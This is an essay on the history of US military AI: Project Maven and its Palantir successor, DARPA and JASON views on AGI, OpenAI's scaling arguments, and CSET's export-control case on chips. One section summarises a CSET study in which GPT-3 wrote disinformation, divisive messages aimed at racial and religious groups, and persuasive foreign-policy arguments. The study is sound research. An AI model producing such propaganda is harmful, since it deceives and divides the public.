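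So the same software could be both "80 percent accurate" and "wrong more than half the time." The first figure might be the share of real objects it labeled correctly, and the second the share of its alerts that were false. It is hard to say more because the 80 percent figure came without an explanation of how it was measured. The performance details are also blacked out in the published version of the Inspector General's 2022 evaluation, which criticizes Maven's team for not putting its metrics and procedures into writing.

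### What Maven cost

Allen put the initial cost at about $70 million. The Pentagon asked Congress for $221.2 million in research money for fiscal year 2020, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). Smaller requests for operations and equipment brought the total to about $250 million. Planned research spending then fell to around $45 million a year.

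The same document lists zeros for 2018 and 2019 because Maven's money came from a different budget line in those years. Kraus says the budget is now classified. Neither Allen nor the budget request gives the size of the team after the first six members.

### Two projects closer to the trigger

In 2017 Maven's detections went to an analyst, and several people stood between that analyst and any decision to fire. The Army's Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, or ATLAS, would also use computer vision, but its suggestions would go to gunners in tanks and other combat vehicles, who would have loaded weapons and very little time to check them. In early 2019 the Army asked companies for technology that would let a crew find, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than it could by hand.

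After headlines about AI-powered killing machines, the Army amended its notice to say that ATLAS would follow the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and officials said a soldier would still decide whether to fire. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." As Manson told Hendrix, this does not promise that a human will always be in the loop, and it seems to allow a person to merely supervise.

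The AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA finished in August 2020, tested AI in air combat rather than computer vision. Eight teams built software to fly a simulated F-16 fighter, and their programs fought one another. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot in all five rounds.

Heron trained its program with reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions, receives a numerical reward when it does well, and adjusts toward the actions that earned more reward. Nobody has to label data, because the simulator calculates the reward. Heron's program chose when to shoot, but the guns and the opponent were simulated. The program also had advantages that a pilot would not have in the air, including perfect information about the other aircraft's position. DARPA wanted pilots to trust software with the flying so that they could concentrate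 on managing the battle.

AlphaDogfight made a stronger case for computing power than Maven did. A simulator can generate practice for as long as someone pays for the computers, so a team with more computers can give its system more practice. The advantage is much less clear for problems without a simulator or an obvious winner.

### The Google protest

Cukor badly wanted Google to work on Maven. Its DeepMind laboratory did not respond to him and he made no progress with its Google Brain research group, so he turned to Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. Manson says Cukor hoped the company would supply both the detectors and a kind of Google Earth for war.

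In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed Google's role in Project Maven. eWeek's *Google Putting AI Technology to Work Evaluating Military Drone Images* (2018) quotes a company spokesman saying the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only." He described the work as a pilot project that used Google's open-source software on unclassified data.

Many employees were not reassured, and in a public letter they objected to helping the government with military surveillance "and potentially lethal outcomes." By May, nearly a dozen had resigned and thousands had signed an internal petition to cancel the contract, according to C4ISRNet.

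The protesters' best argument was that nobody can separate the harmless uses of this software from the lethal ones. A program that finds a vehicle in drone footage works the same way whether soldiers want to avoid an ambush or plan an attack. C4ISRNet adds that Google had built on open-source software, so the Pentagon could keep developing the result however it chose. Others objected to the software's errors. Liz O'Sullivan, who left the AI company Clarifai in January 2019 over its work on Maven, asked what error rate is acceptable "when you're taking a human life."

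Defense officials replied that better intelligence protects people. Justin Poole, deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, emphasized the danger to American troops, and Captain Sean Heritage of the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office said that Maven was meant to minimize collateral damage. Heritage also repeated Work's complaint that Google's employees seemed to have less trouble helping to develop AI in China. The charge of inconsistency is reasonable, but it is irrelevant to whether Maven would help kill people.

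Later evidence supports the protesters on that question. Manson, in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, writes that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. Work told her that he had wanted a system that would identify targets and pair them with weapons, and that might eventually run automatically. These are recollections, but the February 2019 budget request also lists increased lethality among the goals, which is hard to reconcile with "non-offensive uses only." The request mentions "Automatic Target Recognition" too, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because engineers use the term for recognizing military objects of any kind.

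It is unclear whether Google's employees were right to refuse, since more accurate targeting could kill fewer bystanders. One member of the Maven team later blamed their protest for the deaths of ten civilians in a 2021 American drone strike in Kabul, arguing that better AI on drone cameras would have saved them. The strike did not involve Maven, and his claim is speculative. An object detector might have picked out the children near the car, but it could not have corrected the central mistake of taking an aid worker for a terrorist.

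Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. The practical effect was limited. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Microsoft and Amazon were willing to take Google's place. Google dropped both restrictions in 2025.

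### From drone video to a targeting system

Maven soon expanded beyond drone video. By the end of 2018, people at more than 60 sites were using its software, which could also process text, photographs and security-camera footage. In its 2019 budget request, the Pentagon added captured enemy material, acoustic intelligence and infrared satellite data to the project. It also planned to move the algorithms onto the drones and other sensor platforms themselves.

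Users needed one screen to see all of this on. After Google's decision, Cukor approached Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had helped introduce in Afghanistan. Palantir took some persuading because it wanted to do the analysis, not just build the display. It competed with other companies for about six months, and its prototype became the Maven Smart System. Some people accused Cukor of favoring Palantir, which he firmly denies. As Manson understands it, no investigation upheld the accusation, though she thinks he always expected Palantir to win.

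In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for targeting. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used it to help the Ukrainians find Russian forces. The Americans called the locations they passed on "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia directly. They sent 70 on some days and 267 on one day.

*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year deal to give thousands of users at five combatant commands access to Maven. NATO acquired its own version in 2025.

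The Pentagon has since added large language models to Maven. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had taken over much of the project, told Manson that computer vision raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models raised it to 5,000. These figures describe capacity and don't measure how many of the targets would be the right ones.

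Maven's largest test so far was the 2026 war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is about 340 a day, far below the claimed capacity. Manson warned that AI was not necessarily the reason for the pace of the strikes. She also pointed out that the United States had not achieved its stated aims despite hitting so many targets.

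Commanders still make the final decision to strike. But Manson found that people used to be involved at six points in the cycle leading to a lethal action, and that Maven Smart System replaced them at three and left them supervising at a fourth. One officer described approving the software's conclusions in quick succession.

The Pentagon has also argued with Anthropic, whose model Claude is among those in the system. Anthropic wanted to rule out Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a "supply chain risk," according to the Brennan Center. Kraus observes that other companies, including Google, were more accommodating.

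By September 2026 Maven had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January, and had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). In March the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make it a formal program of record by the end of the fiscal year. The contract ceiling passed $1 billion in 2025. Poland signed a contract for the software in November 2026, according to *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026).

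### What Maven taught officials

Officials learned from Maven that good data takes a lot of human work and that data collected for one purpose may be of little use for another. An Air Force general described a detector trained on images of a missile from one angle. When shown the same missile from a different angle, it was right 25 percent of the time but confident that it was right 90 percent of the time. When the Pentagon later wanted algorithms that could recognize Chinese ships, the team had to collect a huge new set of images. Even then, spray on a drone boat's camera could make the software lose its target.

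Adoption was at least as hard. The algorithms that failed in Somalia improved partly because someone sat with the operators and adjusted the software to suit them. Engineers also had to fit new algorithms into intelligence systems designed before modern AI existed. Cukor believed that the military should use AI in real wars before it was reliable, because nothing else would improve it or teach troops to trust it. Maven's history gives his view some support, but the method is uncomfortable because people in the war zone suffer much of the harm from its errors.

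Officials learned less about scale from Maven. They saw that AI needs special computers, which many of their colleagues didn't know, but they treated computing power as a requirement to meet. Robert Work had asked the team to identify what it needed, and once it had enough GPUs to train its detectors, it had little reason to ask what a thousand times as many would do.

Computer vision in the 2010s did not require enormous amounts of compute. The Toronto group trained its 2012 network for about six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Training GPT-3 took nearly 200,000 times as much compute, even assuming both cards ran at full speed throughout.

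Maven's main problem was its need for labeled data, which more computing power would not have solved. Its detectors learned from labeled frames, so a bigger network would still have needed people to mark trucks from every angle. OpenAI's language models did not need such labels. Someone whose experience of AI came from Maven would reasonably have concluded that the country with the best labeled data would win.

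Cukor may have been an exception. Manson says Cukor had always argued that transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, were the future of military AI. If he was saying this in 2018, he was well ahead of most people in Washington. But Manson does not give a date, and Cukor could have expected language models to be useful without accepting the scaling argument.

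## How did the scaling argument reach Washington, and what did GPT-3 add?

Between 2016 and 2018, the White House, a group of scientists advising the Pentagon, and the research agency DARPA broadly agreed that machine learning was already very useful, but that artificial general intelligence was a long way off and would probably require new ideas. People outside the government, above all at OpenAI, suggested that it might mainly require more computing power. In 2020, this argument convinced some people who later became government officials.

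### Why reviewers put AGI decades away

The White House review was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). An interagency subcommittee that included the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Department wrote it after five public workshops and 161 written submissions. The council agreed with what it saw as the consensus among private-sector experts that AGI was at least decades away. The cover letter called human-level machines "very unlikely" within 20 years.

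The council's main reason was that successful AI programs were all specialized. Each application seemed to need a different method, and decades of attempts to extend narrow programs into general ones had made little progress. The council also distrusted optimistic predictions. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty years.

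The forecasting evidence was less clear. The council cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave human-level AI at least a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040, then only 24 years away. It called such predictions highly uncertain and cited a review that found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip. But if forecasts that far ahead are so unreliable, it is also hard to be confident that AGI will take decades.

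In January 2017 the Pentagon received a more technical opinion from JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) drew on unclassified briefings, largely from academics. JASON's members described the recent progress of neural networks as a revolution but saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI." They wrote that most computer scientists considered talk of an existential threat uninformed at best. They also noted that none of the five elements of Robert Work's Third Offset Strategy depended on AGI.

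JASON pointed out that AlphaGo, which beat a human Go champion in 2016, had combined neural networks with reinforcement learning and a massive search through possible moves. A 1997 New York Times article had predicted that such a victory would be a sign of true artificial intelligence, but AlphaGo needed no breakthrough in general machine thinking. Deep Blue had likewise won at chess mostly by searching very fast.

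JASON was right about AlphaGo, but the same reasoning can explain away almost any success. People say that a task requires general intelligence, a machine does it some other way, and people conclude that the task was easier than they had thought. One remedy is to decide in advance which achievements would count. The White House council had made a start by asking researchers what might suggest that AGI was approaching, and they gave three kinds of answer:

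- Single programs would handle broader and less structured tasks. A robot that did the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person would be one example.
- One method would take over a range of applications that had previously required several.
- Researchers would solve a specific hard problem, most often transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned from one task to another. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

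The council recommended that its AI subcommittee watch for such milestones, at home and abroad, and report regularly to senior officials.

The council thought that fears about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy." It believed the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to work on present ones, such as security and privacy, and to fund some long-term research. It thought the government should do nearly all of this whether or not the fears were justified. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that regards advanced AI as an extreme danger, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), because the council had acknowledged the debate about AI risk and backed research on longer-term capabilities.

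This is sensible advice about safety research. It works less well if powerful AI depends on something scarce that a government might want to control, such as advanced chips.

### Why DARPA wanted to get past machine learning

DARPA's leaders divided the history of AI into three waves. In the first, experts wrote rules by hand, as they do for tax software. In the second, which DARPA called statistical learning, engineers trained models on large amounts of data. The third wave, "contextual adaptation," was mostly still to come. In *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides from her time as DARPA's director, Prabhakar called the second wave "amazingly effective" but said it had "fundamental limitations."

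DARPA had seen for itself how well statistical learning could work. In 2004 it held a desert race for self-driving cars, and no car got farther than eight miles. The cars' vision systems could not tell whether a dark shape was a shadow or a rock. A year later five cars finished the course, and the main change was that teams had started using machine learning. John Launchbury, who ran DARPA's Information Innovation Office, told this story in a guide to the three waves, DARPA (2017).

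His main complaint was that second-wave systems were "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable." An image program would caption many pictures well, then write a caption that no person would. Engineers could also cause errors on purpose. They took a picture that the software had labeled a panda and added a pattern too faint for people to notice, and the software then labeled it a gibbon with 99 percent confidence.

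JASON thought the problem might be fundamental, because a neural network fits an extremely complicated shape in a space with millions of dimensions, which leaves engineers with little intuition about where it will fail. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, JASON warned that the usual methods of verifying software might not work on these systems at all, which was "a potential roadblock" to military use.

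Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018, shared this concern. He said at Harvard in late 2017 or early 2018 that making a leading image classifier label a tank as a school bus had become a favorite "parlor trick" among computer science undergraduates. The transcript is in the Belfer Center's *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

Officials at both agencies also complained that the software needed too much data. Launchbury said a handwriting program needed 50,000 or 100,000 examples to become pretty good, and that he would soon get bored showing his child that many. Matheny said toddlers do not need to see a thousand chairs to recognize one. Steven Walker, who succeeded Prabhakar, said training had to "cover every eventuality," which was costly and "ultimately impossible."

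Launchbury also wanted software that could explain its conclusions, identifying a cat by its ears, paws and fur instead of just reporting that "cat" had the highest probability. Intelligence agencies had a practical need for such explanations. One IARPA program, Mercury, searched intercepted communications for signs of military mobilization or terrorism, and Matheny said analysts would not trust a warning unless they could see the evidence behind it. IARPA was willing to give up some performance, perhaps 10 percent, to get an explanation.

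DARPA hoped the third wave would solve all these problems by giving software a model of how things work. A handwriting program might start with a model of how a hand moves to write each numeral. It could then learn a new character from one or two examples and explain its answer.

In September 2018 DARPA announced that it would spend more than $2 billion over several years on a campaign called AI Next. DARPA (2018) counted more than 20 programs that were trying to get beyond second-wave methods and more than 60 others that applied AI in some way. This was a serious commitment, given that the Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI was just over $600 million in fiscal year 2016 and $927 million in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. But DARPA was not giving up on machine learning. DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare* quotes DARPA's deputy director, Peter Highnam, saying of the second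 wave that "there's a lot more to do."

Most of DARPA's complaints accurately described the software of 2017, but it was much less clear that they described permanent limits of the method. A larger network trained on more varied data might need fewer examples of each new task, a possibility Launchbury did not discuss.

### How much they thought computing power mattered

All of these reviewers considered hardware. JASON explained that researchers had worked out the basic designs of neural networks by the 1980s, then waited more than 20 years for large labeled datasets and chips fast enough to use them. It wrote that the size of a network and its dataset "remains limited by available hardware for training." JASON recommended that the Pentagon give its researchers access to large-scale GPU training platforms and keep its investment in AGI modest. Prabhakar's slides listed efficient processors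 among the reasons for the second wave's success and included a graph of the electrical power needed to run a network with a billion parameters.

Matheny went further than the others. His host at Harvard, Eric Rosenbach, asked whether better algorithms or better data had done more for machine learning. Matheny answered that the algorithms hadn't changed all that much in 25 years and that the greatest gains had come from labeled data and computing. "Computing especially," he added, before deciding that it was a fairly even split. He also admitted that IARPA tended to underestimate what was possible. Its managers would choose a target that seemed barely achievable, and the researchers would beat it. In IARPA's speech and translation programs, researchers had cut the time to train a system for a new language from nine months or more to a week.

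Matheny thought that computing had driven AI progress, but at Harvard he looked to neuroscience rather than predicting that computing would continue to drive it. An IARPA program called MICrONS was studying circuits in animal brains to find out how brains learn from so little data. In a speech at an IBM forum, reported by MeriTalk, he said that supercomputers used about a million times as much energy as a human brain on similar tasks and performed worse. This comparison makes studying the brain look like a more efficient route to progress than building bigger computers.

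JASON came close to the argument by thinking about data. Its members included a street scene with an accordion player in their report and asked whether the person standing nearby would put money in the musician's bag, a question no machine could then answer. They thought it "by no means impossible" that deep learning would someday manage a plausible discussion of this, but they thought it would need a dataset that captured a wide enough range of human behavior. OpenAI later found something like this in the text of the internet, but it also needed enough computing power to learn from it.

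Matheny's worries about AI were fairly practical. Eaves (2017), who interviewed him for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, lists AI, biotechnology and cybertechnology as the potential threats that concerned him most. At Harvard he said he was less afraid of Skynet than of "digital Flubber," meaning machines that do the wrong thing because people gave them poor instructions or bad data. He also worried about countries automating the command of nuclear weapons.

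Matheny brought a similar caution to IARPA's choice of research. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023), he recalled adding questions to the agency's standard list for new programs, asking how long a rival nation would need to turn the technology into a weapon and whether the United States would regret having developed it if someone stole it. He thought it prudent to assume at least a 10 percent chance of theft, even for highly classified work. In 2019 he became the founding director of CSET, whose researchers would do much of the early work on AI chips.

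### OpenAI's first approaches to the government

Technology investors and researchers, including Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, founded OpenAI in December 2015. It openly aimed to build AGI, which official reviewers considered remote. Its leaders had an interest in persuading the government otherwise, because they would need a lot of money.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that Altman, starting in 2017, had repeatedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. When officials pressed him for a source, he answered, "I've heard things," according to Landymore's summary of the New Yorker's findings, *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was "just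 being used as a sales pitch." The intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*.

This account became public nine years after the first meetings, and the official's verdict is one person's opinion. Still, the account fits what other officials were saying about China at the time. China had a national AI plan, but when Matheny described Chinese policy at Harvard, he said it read almost like an IARPA or DARPA program and listed targets such as 98 percent accuracy in speech recognition and 95 percent in machine translation. These are goals for narrow AI, and a government could meet all of them without getting noticeably closer to AGI.

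If the New Yorker's account is right, some intelligence officials first heard about a race to AGI from a man who wanted billions of dollars and could not support his main claim. They had good reason to be skeptical, but the episode may have made it easier to dismiss the more careful arguments that came later.

The same article describes a 2017 proposal that OpenAI's staff called the "countries plan." Brockman considered playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Page Hedley, the company's ethics adviser, had suggested an international body to prevent an arms race. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described Brockman's idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous. OpenAI dropped the plan some months later, after several employees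 threatened to quit. OpenAI never proposed the plan to Washington, but it suggests that the company's leaders were treating AGI as a question of national power around the time JASON was telling the Pentagon to keep its AGI investments modest.

OpenAI also made its case in public. Brockman testified at a Senate hearing on AI in November 2016, and both he and Clark appeared before House committees in 2018. By the time of Brockman's House hearing that June, OpenAI had better evidence than rumors about China.

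### A 300,000-fold increase in five years

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, a short analysis of how much computing power researchers had used to train the best-known AI systems. It covered systems from the Toronto image network of 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a late-2017 version of DeepMind's Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself. Over that period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold.

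This corresponds to roughly 18 doublings in 62 months:

300,000 ≈ 2^18.2

62 months / 18.2 ≈ 3.4 months per doubling

Cheaper computing explains only a small part of this increase. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows only about sixfold in 62 months. The remaining factor of 50,000 had to come largely from companies deciding to spend more, as developers used many more chips, ran them for longer, and switched to chips better suited to neural networks.

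An official who had heard that computers were steadily improving could easily have missed that the computing power used by the most ambitious AI projects was growing far faster than computers were improving. Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend might well continue for a while and urged governments to prepare for systems much more capable than those of 2018.

But their figures measured only what went into the systems. A 300,000-fold increase in compute could have brought huge improvements in AI or a great deal of waste, and comparing an image classifier with a Go program doesn't show which. The scaling law of 2020 later linked compute to results.

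The growth in spending was also bound to slow down. GPT-3 is a useful check because it was among the largest training runs made public by May 2020. It took about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had two and a half years earlier. If the 2018 trend had continued over that period, the largest run would have taken about 500 times as much. This estimate follows OpenAI in assuming that the Toronto network's graphics cards ran at about a third of full speed, which means GPT-3 took nearly 600,000 times as much compute as that network. The previous comparison gave a factor of nearly 200,000 because it assumed the cards ran at full speed.

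The trend in spending had therefore already broken when GPT-3 arrived, but the relation between compute and performance still held. An official who heard both described as "exponential progress in AI" could easily have confused them, though they have different implications. If performance depends reliably on compute but compute is getting harder to afford, it matters even more who can buy the chips.

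### What changed Ben Buchanan's mind

Ben Buchanan was a Georgetown professor working at CSET when OpenAI published GPT-3, and joined the White House staff in 2021. In ChinaTalk's interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he gives one of the clearest accounts of how a future official came to accept the scaling argument.

Buchanan had studied cyber operations and became curious about AI in 2014 or 2015, without knowing where it was heading. He says that "the real turning point" came between 2018 and 2020, "when the scaling laws crystallized." The strongest technical signal was the January 2020 paper from Amodei and his colleagues, several of whom later founded Anthropic. Buchanan recalls that a few people already had an intuition that computing power was driving progress, and that the paper "put real math" behind it. GPT-3 then added evidence that a large investment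 would produce a more capable machine. Together, the paper and GPT-3 convinced him and others who were about to join the Biden administration.

Buchanan now believes that events have proved him right, and people who believe that tend to remember being sure. He is fairly careful about this, though, and says that in 2021 he could not prove his views to anyone and that the importance of computing power was at best a reasonable inference.

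His writing from the time supports what he said in the interview. In the summer of 2020, when his CSET paper *The AI Triad* came out, he also argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should pay less attention to data and more to computing power, an idea that other analysts were turning into a strategy toward China. The essay is better evidence than the interview because he wrote it more than two years before ChatGPT, when he could not have known how well larger models would do.

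The scaling paper alone would not have convinced many people in government, because its curves did not show what a better model could do. GPT-3 made this much more concrete, because people could type in a request and read the response.

GPT-3 was also relevant to the milestones that researchers had given the White House in 2016. A single model could translate, answer trivia questions, do some arithmetic and write passable verse, tasks for which engineers would previously have built separate systems. That looks a lot like one method taking over applications that had required several. GPT-3 also partly addressed the problem of transfer learning, since it picked up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. It did not help with the milestone of a housecleaning robot.

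DARPA's forecasts look mixed by the same test. Launchbury had expected that learning from one or two examples would require software with a model of how things work, and GPT-3 did something similar with a much larger version of a second-wave network. DARPA's complaint about how much data such networks need still applied to training, since GPT-3 was first trained on hundreds of billions of tokens and so hardly learned like a child. But a user with a new task cares mostly about how many examples that task requires, and by this measure a larger network had done what DARPA thought would take a new wave.

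DARPA's other complaints still applied to GPT-3. It could not reliably explain why it had written something, and it mixed fluent, accurate answers with confident nonsense. The description "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable" fit it well. A Pentagon official who wanted software for identifying targets could have tried GPT-3 in 2020 and reasonably decided it was useless for the job.

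People in Washington did not agree on what counted as AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper published five months after GPT-3, Ilachinski (2020) points out that academic researchers and the Defense Department defined the term differently.

Buchanan compared GPT-3 with GPT-2, which had come out only 15 months earlier, and asked what another hundredfold increase would do. Another well-informed person might have asked whether GPT-3 was good enough to use, and concluded that it wasn't. Buchanan names four others who arrived at the White House in 2021 with similar convictions about computing power: Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins. He says that few people cared about AI then, because the pandemic, Afghanistan and later Ukraine had most of the government's attention.

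### Testing GPT-3 as a propagandist

Buchanan also helped run one of the first serious studies of what GPT-3 might mean for security, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, which CSET published in May 2021. He and his co-authors, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova, wanted to know whether the model could do the work of people who write disinformation, such as the Russian operatives who posed as Americans online before the 2016 election. They divided that work into six tasks and tried GPT-3 on each.

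| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as denial of climate change | Very well, with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story that fits a given worldview, starting from a headline | Well, and more consistently after further training |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten to favor a different conclusion | Reasonably well, in a small test |
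| Seeding | New conspiracy theories in the style of QAnon | It imitated the style easily, but the effect on believers is unknown |
| Wedging | Messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups, to divide people or provoke them to act | Credible within minutes when a person helped, with racist language and stereotypes |
| Persuasion | Arguments meant to change people's minds about foreign policy | Some survey respondents changed their positions |

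The persuasion test is the most interesting because it measured the effect on readers, while the other five mostly measured the quality of the writing. GPT-3 wrote short arguments about whether the United States should withdraw its troops from Afghanistan and whether it should impose sanctions on China, in some cases tailored to readers of a particular political party. The researchers picked out the better arguments, showed them to Americans in an online survey, and asked for their opinions on the two issues.

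Respondents who read five short messages against sanctioning China were about twice as likely to oppose sanctions as those who had not read them.

The survey doesn't show that GPT-3 could swing national opinion. People answered soon after reading, and a view formed in a survey may not last the week. Few Americans have firm opinions about sanctions on China, so these were probably easier to change than opinions on abortion or guns. Respondents also read the messages because they were taking a survey, whereas a propagandist has to get people's attention first. Finally, a person chose which messages to use, so the result reflects human judgment as well as GPT-3's writing. It doesn't show that GPT-3's arguments were better than those an experienced propagandist would have written.

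The researchers emphasized what a person and GPT-3 could do together. An operator could give GPT-3 a theme, collect dozens of attempts and throw away the bad ones in much less time than it would take to write good ones. DARPA's complaint about reliability therefore matters less for propaganda than for weapons. A detector that makes one absurd mistake in ten is dangerous if a gunner relies on it, but a propagandist can delete the one absurd message in ten and post the rest, none of which need to be true.

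For the same reason, CSET's researchers doubted that governments and technology companies could solve the problem by detecting machine-written text. They recommended targeting the means of distribution, especially networks of fake accounts. Messages still have to reach readers, and GPT-3 did not make that easier.

The study gave officials a concrete link between large language models and national security that did not depend on AGI or on any forecast. It was less useful as evidence for the scaling argument, because a test of one model cannot show how good the next one will be. CSET was outside the government, so its experiments show what officials could have read about GPT-3 by May 2021, not that any agency was using it.

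## Why did analysts pick computing power as the point of leverage over China?

GPT-3 persuaded some analysts that more computing power would make AI better. A group of researchers, most of them at CSET, were already arguing that computing power was also the part of AI the United States could most easily control. They began making this case in January 2019, a year before OpenAI published its scaling law.

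### The founding of CSET

Georgetown University started CSET that month with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds causes such as global health, farm animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes. Georgetown's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* described it as the largest center for AI and policy in the United States.

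Jason Matheny, the former director of IARPA, ran the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). His founding team included William Hannas, who had analyzed Chinese science and technology for the CIA, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing. Ben Buchanan joined as a faculty fellow.

According to *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant, CSET aimed to follow technology in countries that concerned US officials, write reports and briefings with practical options, and prepare people for important policy jobs.

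The foundation paid for CSET because it thought that accidents and arms races were among the most important risks from advanced AI, and that national security officials focused too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent either. It feared that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make the risks much worse. It also admitted that CSET might do harm by attracting regulation too early. It is a little surprising, then, that so much of CSET's early work was about keeping China's chip factories behind.

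### A letter to the Commerce Department

In November 2018, the Commerce Department asked the public how it should control exports of emerging technologies, including AI. Matheny (2019) replied on January 10 that software was a poor target because it is easy to copy or steal and hard to define legally. Matheny called controls on AI chips "not currently desirable" because they would push other countries to make their own, and considered the machines that make chips a much better target.

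His main evidence against controlling chips was the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight. Export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors, so China used locally designed ones, and less than a year and a half later TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and Chinese chip companies gained the money and the experience.

This case is a good warning, but it is a limited precedent because a government that wants one prestigious supercomputer will pay almost anything for it, while a Chinese internet company would have to put up with slower or more expensive chips in everything it did. Carrick Flynn made a narrower point about the same case in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He suspected that China had made the replacement chips with imported equipment, in which case the mistake was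 to restrict the chips while still selling the equipment used to make them.

Matheny justified his recommendations by AI's economic value and its uses in intelligence and cybersecurity. He made no prediction about larger models.

### Why data and algorithms were poor targets

American companies publish free software libraries, which Flynn compared to a machinist's shop where anyone can come in and make specialized tools. The companies want as many people as possible to use these libraries, so they have no reason to help the government restrict access. The underlying algorithms are often decades old and already published. An export ban would also have alienated AI researchers, many of them immigrants, soon after the protests over Project Maven.

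Buchanan also argued in Foreign Affairs in August 2020 that China already did well in data and algorithms, so the United States had little to gain by withholding them. Computing power received much less attention because most people treated it as a boring commodity.

This part of the argument is mostly right, but some data and software don't spread easily. The Pentagon's labeled drone footage did not spread, and a company can keep the parameters of its best model secret. Flynn accepted that the US government should control specialized military software and sensitive datasets, and said existing rules already did so. Model parameters are still easier to steal than a $120 million machine, because they fit on a disk.

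### Why the newest chips matter

Any computer can train a neural network eventually, so analysts had to explain why the latest chips were worth controlling. In *Why AI Chips Matter*, CSET researcher Saif Khan (2020) estimated that chips made with the latest manufacturing technology were at least 10 times as cost-effective as similar chips made with old technology, mainly because old chips use so much more electricity. By his estimate, designing a chip specifically for AI multiplied its cost-effectiveness for training by another 10 to 1,000 times.

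A country without the newest chips can therefore still train a given model, but at a higher price. If a training run costs $5 million on the latest AI chips, it might cost $50 million on AI chips made with old technology, which a government can easily afford. If the run costs $1 billion, the same penalty raises the price to $10 billion. A developer could instead keep to its original budget and make do with a tenth of the compute. Under the 2020 scaling law, that would raise the model's loss by about 12 percent:

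10^0.050 ≈ 1.12

Chips give the United States more leverage if the most useful models are very large, and not much if small models are good enough. Khan cited OpenAI's 2018 analysis of how fast training compute was growing, but not the scaling law OpenAI had published three months before his brief. He treated compute as an increasingly expensive bottleneck, which a reader could accept without believing that models would keep improving as they grew.

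### Where the supply chain narrows

An American company such as Nvidia designs a chip using specialized software, mostly made by American companies, and sends the design to a factory, usually in Taiwan or South Korea. Chinese designers did the same. According to ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank, Taiwan's TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910, a leading Chinese AI chip, in 2019.

Chipmakers name each generation after a length in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations that fit more transistors on a chip. Each generation needs a more expensive factory, and by 2020 a leading one cost more than $10 billion. Few companies can sell enough chips to recover that much. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted the companies that could make each generation or a newer one, or planned to, as of 2019:

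| Generation | Mass production began | Chipmakers worldwide | Chinese chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1999 | 94 | 19 |
| 65 nm | 2005 | 36 | 13 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 26 | 8 |
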